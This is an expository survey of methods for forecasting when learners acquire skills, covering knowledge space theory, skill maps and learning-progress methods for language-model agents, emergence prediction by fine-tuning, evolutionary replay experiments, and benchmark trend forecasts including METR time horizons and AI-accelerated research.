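| Adding, multiplying, dividing | Subtracting, averages |
| All except averages | Averages |
| All except multiplying | Multiplying |
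| All except subtracting | Subtracting |
| All five | Nothing further |

The map leaves only six of the 120 conceivable learning orders, without showing how likely each one is. If a student can add and subtract, we know that averages won't come next, but not whether multiplying or dividing will.

The map also shortens the test needed to place a student on it. Six of the 11 states include dividing, so a question about division cuts the possibilities roughly in half. A correct answer also implies that the student can add, unless it was a lucky guess.

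To build a map, researchers ask experienced teachers whether a student who fails at one skill is practically certain to fail at another. In the example, the answers would show that adding is necessary for everything else and that dividing is necessary for averages. These answers leave 13 states, two of which are false because they include dividing but neither subtracting nor multiplying. To remove them, the researchers need to know whether a student who fails at both subtracting and multiplying would also fail at dividing. Teachers answer such harder questions less reliably, so the researchers estimate the answers from student records. Doignon and Falmagne report that in real courses with several hundred skills, this step removed 99% of the false states.

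The theory usually adds two conditions. The first is that whenever one state contains another, a student can get from the smaller to the larger by learning one skill at a time. The second is that knowing more never prevents a student from learning a new skill. If $K$ and $L$ are states with $K\subset L$, and adding skill $q$ to $K$ gives a state, then adding $q$ to $L$ does too.

Together these conditions guarantee that every student can eventually learn everything on the map. A student's history can affect the order of learning, but it can't put any skill permanently out of reach. That may be reasonable for school algebra, but it is doubtful for neural networks, which can lose plasticity, and for language models like the ones that learned a single strategy for unfamiliar arithmetic and never learned the other.

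### How well the maps predict students

ALEKS is a commercial teaching program built on knowledge space theory. Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues (2021), who work for the company that makes it, evaluate the program in *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory*. Its college placement course covers 314 skills, with about $10^{23}$ knowledge states out of $10^{94}$ possible combinations. The program estimates a student's state with at most 29 questions. It also asks one randomly chosen question and leaves the answer out of the estimate, so that the company can use it to check the estimate.

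In about 2.8 million assessments, students got 51% of the extra questions right. In 81% of cases, the program's estimates correctly predicted whether the answer would be right. Students succeeded on 84% of questions about skills the program had classed as known and 10% of those about skills it had classed as unknown. Their success rate fell with distance from the estimated state, from about 27% for skills just outside it to close to zero for the most remote ones. Some of that 27% probably comes from skills that students already had but the program had missed.

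Doignon and Falmagne report results from elementary mathematics, where students chose a skill from their outer fringe (the skills they were judged ready to learn next) and then practised it. The median estimated chance of success was 93%, based on 1.94 million learning attempts.

This is good evidence that most skills on the fringe are learnable, but the students had chosen the skills, and ALEKS offers explanations during practice. In the version that Cosyn and colleagues describe, a skill counts as provisionally learned after a short run of mostly correct answers, and a later assessment may remove it. We also can't tell how much the map contributed to the 93%, because there is no comparison figure for students who practised skills further away. Finally, a high success rate on every option doesn't help to predict which one a student will pick.

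### Skill maps for language models

Researchers can test a link between two skills in a language model by training it on them. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) train one copy of a model on skill B alone and another on an equal mixture of A and B, with the same amount of training for each copy. If the mixture gives a lower loss on B, they draw an arrow from A to B.

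Building the map for $k$ skills takes $k$ runs on single skills and $k(k-1)/2$ runs on pairs, or 276 runs for 23 skills. Researchers can approximate it with less compute by training briefly on each skill and recording which other skills' losses fall. They can also build the map with a small model and use that map to choose data for a larger one.

One test used puzzles in which each letter is 0 or 1 and many letters are defined by other letters, so finding a value may take several steps. A model trained equally on the first three steps learned the third in 36% fewer training updates than one trained on the third alone. In another test, models learned to write questions in Spanish. A model that spent a quarter of its training on this task, and the rest on writing questions in English and answering questions in both languages, reached a 4.1% lower loss than one trained only on that task.

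However, an arrow from A to B here means only that A helps with B, not that B requires A. In three-digit addition, training on the tens digit as well made the ones digit quicker to learn, although you can work out the ones digit without the tens. We therefore can't use such a map to rule out a skill as still out of reach. Chen and colleagues also define a skill by whether training on some examples lowers the average loss on others, so a skill may improve gradually without a clear moment of acquisition.

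The result depends heavily on how researchers divide the data. When Chen and colleagues grouped one dataset by type of instruction, 97.4% of the possible arrows were present. When they grouped a collection of legal texts by source, only 3.9% were. Neither map is much use for working out an order, because nearly all the skills help one another in the first and almost none do in the second. Grouping a third dataset by task category gave a more useful 42.7%.

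Finding the skills automatically was also difficult. In the letter puzzles, where the researchers knew the right grouping, clustering examples by the model's internal representations was at most 39% accurate. Clustering them by how their losses changed over ten training runs reached 61%.

The maps did help with choosing training data. A model with 3 billion weights did better after a billion tokens of a mixture based on a map than after 3 billion tokens drawn equally from every source. This is evidence that the arrows contain information about training, but choosing a better mixture is different from predicting the order in which an ordinary run will gain skills. Chen and colleagues also mention TaskWeb, a project from the same period that mapped 22 language tasks with a looser test, which allowed the helping task to add to the total amount of training.

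### Learning progress

Another approach ignores prerequisites and watches where the learner is improving. Let $P_t(g)$ be the chance that a learner achieves goal $g$ after $t$ episodes of training. Its learning progress over the next $k$ episodes is

$$P_{t+k}(g)-P_t(g)\;\approx\;P_t(g)-P_{t-k}(g).$$

The method uses the right side, which the learner can measure, to estimate the left side, so it assumes that recent progress will continue.

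Recent progress is a poor predictor of further progress near the start and end of a learning curve. Suppose a learner's success rates in six successive tests are 0%, 0%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 100%. After the second test, the learner has shown no progress but is about to start improving. After the fifth, it has just gained 40 points but has only 10 left to gain.

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language-model agent with tens of thousands of goals. Testing each of 25,000 goals once per 1,000 training episodes would take 25 times as many episodes as the training itself. MAGELLAN instead trains a second copy of the agent's language model to predict success from a description of the goal and the scene. When the agent succeeds at one goal, the predictions for similar goals change too. MAGELLAN keeps old versions of this predictor and estimates progress as the difference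 between current and earlier predictions. It uses the absolute difference, so the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting.

The test environment, Little-Zoo, is a text world where the agent picks up objects and grows plants and animals. Growing a lion requires plants, and plants require water, so the agent cannot grow a lion in a scene without water. Of the 25,000 goals, 20,000 were impossible and only 25 involved growing a carnivore. An agent that chose goals uniformly at random would practise a carnivore goal about once in a thousand episodes.

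The researchers trained agents for 500,000 episodes with eight random seeds per method. They compared MAGELLAN with three other methods, which sampled goals evenly, tracked each goal separately, or tracked groups of goals defined by experts. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success in every category. The method with expert groups learned faster, mainly because it could put all the impossible goals in one group and mostly avoid them.

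Gaven and colleagues also compared predicted and actual success on goals that the agents had never practised. The errors below are averages over training, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Type of goal | MAGELLAN | Each goal separately | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
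| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The zero in the third column is a coincidence, because the method that tracks each goal separately predicts failure at any goal it hasn't seen, and its agents never learned to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN predicted success on easy goals very well but was much less accurate on carnivores, which come last in the hierarchy. Each method predicted the success of agents it had trained, so the columns don't compare predictions about the same learner.

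In another experiment, the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training. MAGELLAN adapted well if the agent was already improving at growing carnivores. But if the agent was making no progress on anything, MAGELLAN had no learning progress to use as a guide, and the method with expert groups found the next learnable goals sooner. Learning progress can therefore guide an agent through a skill it has begun to acquire, but does little to predict skills it hasn't begun to learn.

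### Turning mastered goals into single steps

A learner's next skill may depend on how easily it can reuse its earlier ones. In *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), a language model breaks a goal into subgoals, and a much smaller network carries them out. When they achieve the goal, the small network trains on the entire sequence of actions. Once the small network can reliably achieve the goal by itself, the language model can use that goal as a single step in a longer plan.

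A predictor similar to MAGELLAN's estimates how likely the small network is to achieve each subgoal from the present situation, and the program mostly offers the language model subgoals with high estimates. A subgoal with a low estimate might then get no practice, so the agent would never improve at it and the estimate would stay low. To prevent this, the program gives every subgoal a small minimum chance of being offered.

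Carta and colleagues tested HERAKLES on 17 goals in the survival game Crafter, with five seeds and 250,000 training steps. The alternatives learned faster at first but levelled off after the easy goals, while HERAKLES kept improving. The difference was largest when agents had to repeat a skill. HERAKLES collected four pieces of wood in 91% of attempts, although it had trained only on collecting one. BOSS, which starts with skills learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 55% of attempts, and the same kind of language model choosing every elementary action itself succeeded in 7%.

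However, that last agent was better at making a wooden pickaxe, with a 75% success rate to HERAKLES's 47%. The agents had not been trained to make a wooden sword, which has the same prerequisites as the pickaxe. On the sword, that agent scored zero and HERAKLES scored 40%. HERAKLES's sword results had a standard deviation of 37 points between seeds, so its average is a poor forecast for a single run. It would also have been hard to predict how these agents would rank on the sword from their success with the pickaxe.

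### Fine-tuning a weaker model

When a model scores no better than chance on a task, its scores show no progress to extrapolate, but fine-tuning can reveal how close it is to succeeding. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that a model may fail a task when its prompt contains a few examples but succeed after training on more of them. Training on more examples allows weaker models to succeed.

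They measure a model's strength by its pretraining loss $L$, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. They then describe its score on a task as

$$\text{score}=A\max(E-L,0)+B.$$

The score stays at $B$, roughly the level of guessing, until the loss falls below $E$, the point of emergence. Fine-tuning on $D$ examples moves this point according to

$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C,$$

where the researchers fit $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ to the results of many fine-tuning runs.

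Suppose the ability appears at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 2.1 after 1,000 and at 2.0 after 100. Here $\alpha$ is 1, and each tenfold cut in examples lowers the loss at which the ability appears by 0.1. We would then expect a model with ten examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning to begin succeeding at a loss of 1.9.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-weight model saved during its training, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion weights from the same family. On all four tasks, the predicted point was within 0.1 of the true loss. By leaving out the stronger saved versions, they measured how far ahead the method still worked:

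| Task | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure is a little generous, since one forecast from a stronger version narrowly missed.

They also made a forecast they could not check. Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights solved almost none of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark, and the researchers predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Their standard for success looks loose at this scale, because the predicted point is only about 0.15 below the largest model's loss, and an error of 0.1 could change the required size by a factor of two or three.

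The method needs a family of models that differ mainly in size and amount of training. It correctly predicted which of two families trained on different text would acquire the MMLU ability first, so the forecast depends on the training data. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may be less informative about agents that have to combine many skills. The formula gives a single point of emergence, but near that point some seeds may produce the ability and others may not. The 7- and 13-billion-weight models had only one run each, too few to show how much the point varies.

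### Replaying a learner's history

Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life to see whether evolution would take the same course. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* (2016) describes how researchers study this question with laboratory microbes, which they can freeze, revive years later and let evolve again.

The best-known case comes from Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Their growth medium contained plenty of citrate, which they could not use as food. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that one population evolved the ability to use citrate after 15 years, and that it was still the only one after 30.

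One success in twelve is weak evidence about the odds, since it is compatible with a chance anywhere from 0.2% to 38%. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) separates two meanings of "contingent", and the result is compatible with both. The event may have been improbable for every population at all times, or it may have depended on some earlier event and become fairly likely once that had happened.

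Replays can separate these explanations. If the chance of evolving citrate use never changed, replays of equal length should produce it equally often from any starting generation. Blount, Borland and Lenski reported in 2008 that samples from later generations produced it more often, which suggests that something in the population's history had made it more likely. Leon and colleagues argue that citrate use also depended on the bacteria keeping their potential to adapt until competition subsided.

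Replays can also test why part of a population died out. The bacteria that could not use citrate lived alongside those that could for more than 10,000 generations, then went extinct. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) reran that part of the history to look for the cause, in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, challenge the interpretation of the citrate result as a lesson about history. At the least, a replay measures the chance of an outcome under that replay's conditions, and the same change could be rare in one growth medium and common in another.

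With a neural network, the procedure would be:

1. Save the weights at several points in training, along with everything else the algorithm carries forward, such as momentum.
2. From each saved point, start many continuations of equal length with different random data orders.
3. Test every continuation for the skill and count the successes.

Suppose 20 continuations from step 10,000 produce no successes, 20 from step 20,000 produce one, and 20 from step 30,000 produce 15. Something between steps 20,000 and 30,000 probably made the skill much more likely, and continuations from steps in between could narrow down when it happened. The skill may have been possible even at step 10,000, because 20 failures are compatible with a chance of up to 14%.

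A forecaster also has to replay runs that never gained the skill. Fix a deadline, and let $h_t$ be the chance that a run will have gained the skill by then, given its condition at step $t$. Averaged over all runs,

$$\mathbb{E}[h_t]=h_0,$$

so if the odds rise in some runs, they must fall in others. Suppose 10% of runs eventually gain a skill, and halfway through, one run in ten has a 91% chance. The other nine must then average 1%. Someone who replayed only a successful run would see its odds climb and might conclude that the skill had been coming all along, when at the start it was a one-in-ten event.

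Experiments on neural networks have used parts of this design. Kwok and colleagues continued copies of image classifiers from many points in training, but did not test whether the copies gained a skill. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* did test for an ability, but started every continuation from a finished model with some layers reset. Continuing copies from many saved points and testing each for a skill would be the equivalent of the citrate replays. This would take a lot of compute for a large model, since 20 replays of the last tenth of training use as much as two full runs.

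### How far ahead, and with what knowledge?

The methods differ both in how far ahead they can forecast and in what someone has to supply:

| Method | What it needs | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite map | A list of skills and their dependencies | One skill at a time, without a date |
| Learning progress | A description and automatic test for each goal, and attempts by this learner | A short stretch of training, once success has begun to change |
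| Fine-tuning | A test and training examples for the task, and saved models from one family | About two to four times the training compute, on four tasks |
| Replay | A test for the skill and complete saved states | As far as someone can afford to run the copies |

We can't rank the accuracy of these predictions from these results, because the learners ranged from schoolchildren and college applicants to small game-playing agents, language models and bacteria. Success also meant different things, such as passing a practice exercise for a student or just beginning to do better than chance for a language model.

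Every method also needs someone to specify the skill. MAGELLAN comes closest to relaxing this requirement, because it can estimate success at goals the agent has never tried. But the unfamiliar goals in its experiment belonged to the same four families as the practised ones, and the researchers had written the checks for success in advance. HERAKLES likewise starts with a list of goals.

A developer could use the cheaper methods to decide when to pay for replays. Known prerequisites can help identify which tasks are worth testing, and fine-tuning can show which of those a model is close to learning. Replays would then be worth paying for mainly for skills that some runs gain and others don't, since those are the hardest to predict from a single run.

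## Do capability trends predict learners whose skills build on one another?

Most forecasts of language models extend a curve drawn through the scores of past models. This method has predicted total scores across many skills fairly well, even though the curve contains no information about which skills make others possible. It has been less accurate for particular skills.

### How a trend forecast works

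A test score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve. If $x$ is a model's release date, or the logarithm of the computing power used to train it, the predicted score is

$$y=\sigma(ax+b),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The forecaster chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit past scores, then puts in a later date. The date is a proxy for growing computing power and better methods, and has no effect of its own.

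*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six versions of this method. Two predict the score directly from date or compute. The other four first use date or compute, $x$, to predict a measure of general ability, $z=cx+d$, and then convert it into a score, $y=\sigma(ez+f)$. The measure is either PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, or an Elo rating, which comes from people choosing the better of two models' answers.

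To test the methods, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors for the best models of each period, over six benchmarks, were:

| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
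| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors give little idea of how accurate the methods are a year or more ahead.

### A forecast for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. They made one forecast for models in a simple, uniform set-up and another for models with the best publicly known tools and prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple set-up and 62.2% with the best tools and prompts. The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% and 87%, respectively.

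The upper forecast was about six points too high. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the leading scores were still close to that in January. The lower forecast was probably much too low, because models using mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal program, had passed 74%. This comparison is rough because the researchers used a different set-up. But they had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because the forecasts did not account for new models that reason at length before answering.

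The benchmark also had serious flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem could therefore score as low as 84%, which is below the upper forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a ceiling of 100%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. The forecast predicted the published score reasonably well, but we can't say how well it predicted programming ability.

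### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. As Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define it, a model's 50% time horizon is the time that people typically take over tasks the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve, which we can write as

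$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Over the full series since 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In a year, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 18 hours at the slower rate and 86 hours at the faster one.

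The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. With METR's earlier task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. New tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This is expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down on a log scale without changing its slope. The shift does change the date when the line reaches a given horizon. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves that date by almost five months. The analysis could not test whether METR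 used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would also affect the slope.

A steady doubling time also doesn't imply steady growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore required a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

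METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with its older tasks, and the best models reached that range in spring 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

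### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks. It gives each model an ability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, so that the model's expected score on the benchmark is $\sigma(\alpha(C-D))$. The index can keep rising after models reach the ceiling of individual benchmarks, because harder benchmarks can replace them.

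Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year from April 2024 to December 2025, about 90% faster than before. Extending that rate from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives 166 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year would have given just under 159. The trend therefore predicted the total well once it had settled at the new rate, but a forecast based on the older data would have missed about half of the year's progress.

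The index and the time horizon also roughly agree. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. Fifteen points a year would then mean a doubling every four months. Both measures depend heavily on tasks that a program can check, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

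Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, where one degree is always the same difference in temperature. If so, we can say that GPT-6 Astra is more able than GPT-5, but whether progress is "accelerating" may depend on the scale. For example, taking the logarithm of every horizon turns an exponential curve into a straight line without changing the order of the models. A trend forecast can still usefully predict later values on the same scale, but we can't use it to work out how much difference the next 15 points will make.

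### How forecasters have done

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions. It later checked their predictions for three AI benchmarks and for whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress. On average, the experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

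Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes making a similar error despite knowing the trend well. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, slightly more than the long-run trend implied. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

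Forecasts have also been too high. Commenters in a forum thread (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*) compared results from around the release of GPT-5 with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In the scenario, SWE-bench scores reached 85% by the end of the month in which GPT-5 was released, but actual scores were about 75%. One commenter also thought GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against a curve that reached four hours by the end of 2025. But Naam's version of METR's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the curve was only a few months early on that measure.

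Narrower abilities can depart further from their trends. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to forecast how long a task models could handle without writing out their reasoning. Its median prediction was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, later put that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model was near the limit of what their tasks could measure, but even the bottom of their wider range, 8 minutes, was above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028.

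### Why totals can be smoother than their parts

Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen, which found that compute predicts language models' combined performance on a large collection of tasks but not their performance on individual tasks. Averaging across tasks can produce this pattern by itself.

Suppose an index counts how many of 100 skills a system has. Each skill appears suddenly, in a month that is equally likely to be any from 1 to 100, independently of the others. The total will still rise almost in a straight line. After 50 months, the system will have about 50 skills, with a standard deviation of five, but the date of any one skill has a standard deviation of 29 months.

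The example depends on independence, which prerequisites tend to remove. If 30 of the skills require one earlier skill and follow soon after it, the total may jump by 30 points, on a date as uncertain as that of the earlier skill. More generally, let $p$ be the chance that the system has a given skill by some date, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two skills on that date. For $n$ skills, the variance of the share it has is

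$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

With $p$ at one half, the standard deviations are:

| Correlation between skills | 100 skills | 10,000 skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.05 | 12 points | 11 points |
| 0.3 | 28 points | 27 points |

Adding skills to an index doesn't make it much more predictable if the skills are even slightly correlated. A broad index can therefore be forecast well only if its skills don't all depend on the same event.

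The date of the first success is easier to predict when more developers are trying. Suppose each laboratory finds the crucial earlier skill at a random date within the 100 months, independently of the others. With one laboratory, the expected date is month 50, with a standard deviation of 29 months. With five, the first success comes around month 17 on average, with a standard deviation of 14 months, and with ten it comes around month 9, with a standard deviation of 8 months. A record of the best model from any laboratory is therefore less sensitive to one laboratory's bad luck than a record of that laboratory's own models.

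Developers also redirect effort towards whatever is lagging. If a model writes good code but makes mistakes in spreadsheets, customers complain and the developer collects more training material on spreadsheets. This pulls the total back towards its trend, as in Page's Balancing Process, where drawing one colour makes the other more likely. But the developer has to notice the weakness and have a way to train against it. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to use when nobody can define success clearly or check it quickly, as when a researcher decides what to study next. In METR's November tests, METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations that models designed to be useful. An index made mostly of automatically checkable tasks could keep rising smoothly while skills like designing evaluations lagged.

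The laboratories aren't fully independent either, because they use similar chips and data and many of the same published methods. One discovery or shortage can therefore affect them all. Reinforcement learning has improved both mathematics and coding, and models that reason at length appeared at several companies within months of one another. These advances probably contributed to the faster growth since 2024. A forecaster who treated each benchmark as separate evidence would have been too confident that the old rate would continue.

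### When AI systems do the research

AI research may now be a shared cause of this kind. If AI systems speed up the development of better ones, the trend changes the process that produced it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's judgment that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has deployed externally that meets its "High" threshold for self-improvement.

Whether this leads to runaway growth depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the next 15 points on an index take a year, and every 15 points doubles the speed of research:

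| Work needed for each further 15 points | Years for successive 15-point gains |
|---|---|
| The same | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| Twice the previous amount | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Three times the previous amount | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 |

In the first row, the waits add up to at most two years, however many points the index gains. In the second, progress is steady, and in the third it slows, even though AI keeps making research faster. All three rows have the same first year, so a curve fitted to that year cannot distinguish them.

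The best evidence on actual speed comes from the 11 weeks METR's researchers spent at Anthropic. According to the November report, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

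Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if that is accurate, research as a whole can speed up much less. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/12},$$

which is 1.9 when $f$ is about 52%. The remaining work would then take up most of the time, and even infinitely fast AI on the first 52% would raise the total to only about 2.1. Further acceleration would require AI to take over more kinds of work.

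Outside researchers can't properly check METR's conclusion. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The acceleration is also clearest in unreleased models, so a forecaster with only public scores might see no change beyond one unusually strong release.

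Another explanation, which Naam argues for, is that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending and growth in other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Lewis's objection applies too, since the factor of 1.9 depends on the assumption that a point on Anthropic's index represents the same amount of progress as it did two years ago.

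OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam uses a stricter standard, 80% success, and finds much less progress. By his adjusted calculation, agents meet that standard only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. A forecast based on benchmarks would imply tasks 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

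These figures are compatible, because success on real research tasks falls slowly as the tasks get longer. Which figure matters depends on how people use the agents. If a researcher can quickly check an agent's work and discard failures, a 46% success rate on half-day tasks saves a lot of time. If nobody checks, and each step relies on the one before, an 80% success rate may be far too low.

Several prominent forecasters expect the feedback to outweigh any bottlenecks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, who now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Cotra, who works at METR, says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic. However,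 thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and research could still run into one that hasn't mattered yet. The data are stronger evidence of faster progress on Anthropic's index than of which row of the table we are in.

### Which forecasts path dependence weakens most

Path dependence most reduces the accuracy of forecasts about specific skills. OpenAI's overall success rates average over large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Someone who correctly forecast the overall rate would still not know which of these would improve next. Near the threshold for a skill, even the random seed can determine whether a model learns it.

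It is also hard to predict when a skill will first appear, because when a score rises slowly, a small error in the predicted score becomes a large error in the date. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. People sometimes disagree about the date even afterwards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

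A forecast for a single developer can't rely on other laboratories succeeding where that one fails. Feedback from AI research could make this problem worse. A company that happens to get a useful research skill first would work faster and might extend its lead, much as early draws from Pólya's urn influence later ones. But competitors can copy methods, hire staff and learn from published results, which would narrow the gap. Anthropic made the redactions because the details could help others go faster, so it evidently thinks competitors could use them. A forecast for the best model anywhere depends less on which effect is stronger, because only one developer needs to succeed.

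## Are there limits in principle to forecasting an open-ended learner?

Forecasters can often reduce their errors by collecting more data or fitting a better curve. Some researchers argue that no amount of data would make certain learners forecastable. Their arguments draw on the definition of open-endedness, the theory of computation and non-ergodicity. Most of these arguments support weaker conclusions than they first appear to.

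### Novel but learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system's products and tries to predict later ones. The products might be scientific discoveries, game levels or an agent's behaviours. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are novel and learnable.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended AI, write these conditions as inequalities. Let $L(t,s)$ be the observer's expected error in predicting the product at time $s$ from everything seen up to an earlier time $t$. The products are novel if

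$$\text{for all } t<s \text{ there is some } u>s \text{ with } L(t,u)>L(t,s),$$

and learnable if

$$L(t',s)<L(t,s)\quad\text{for all } t<t'<s.$$

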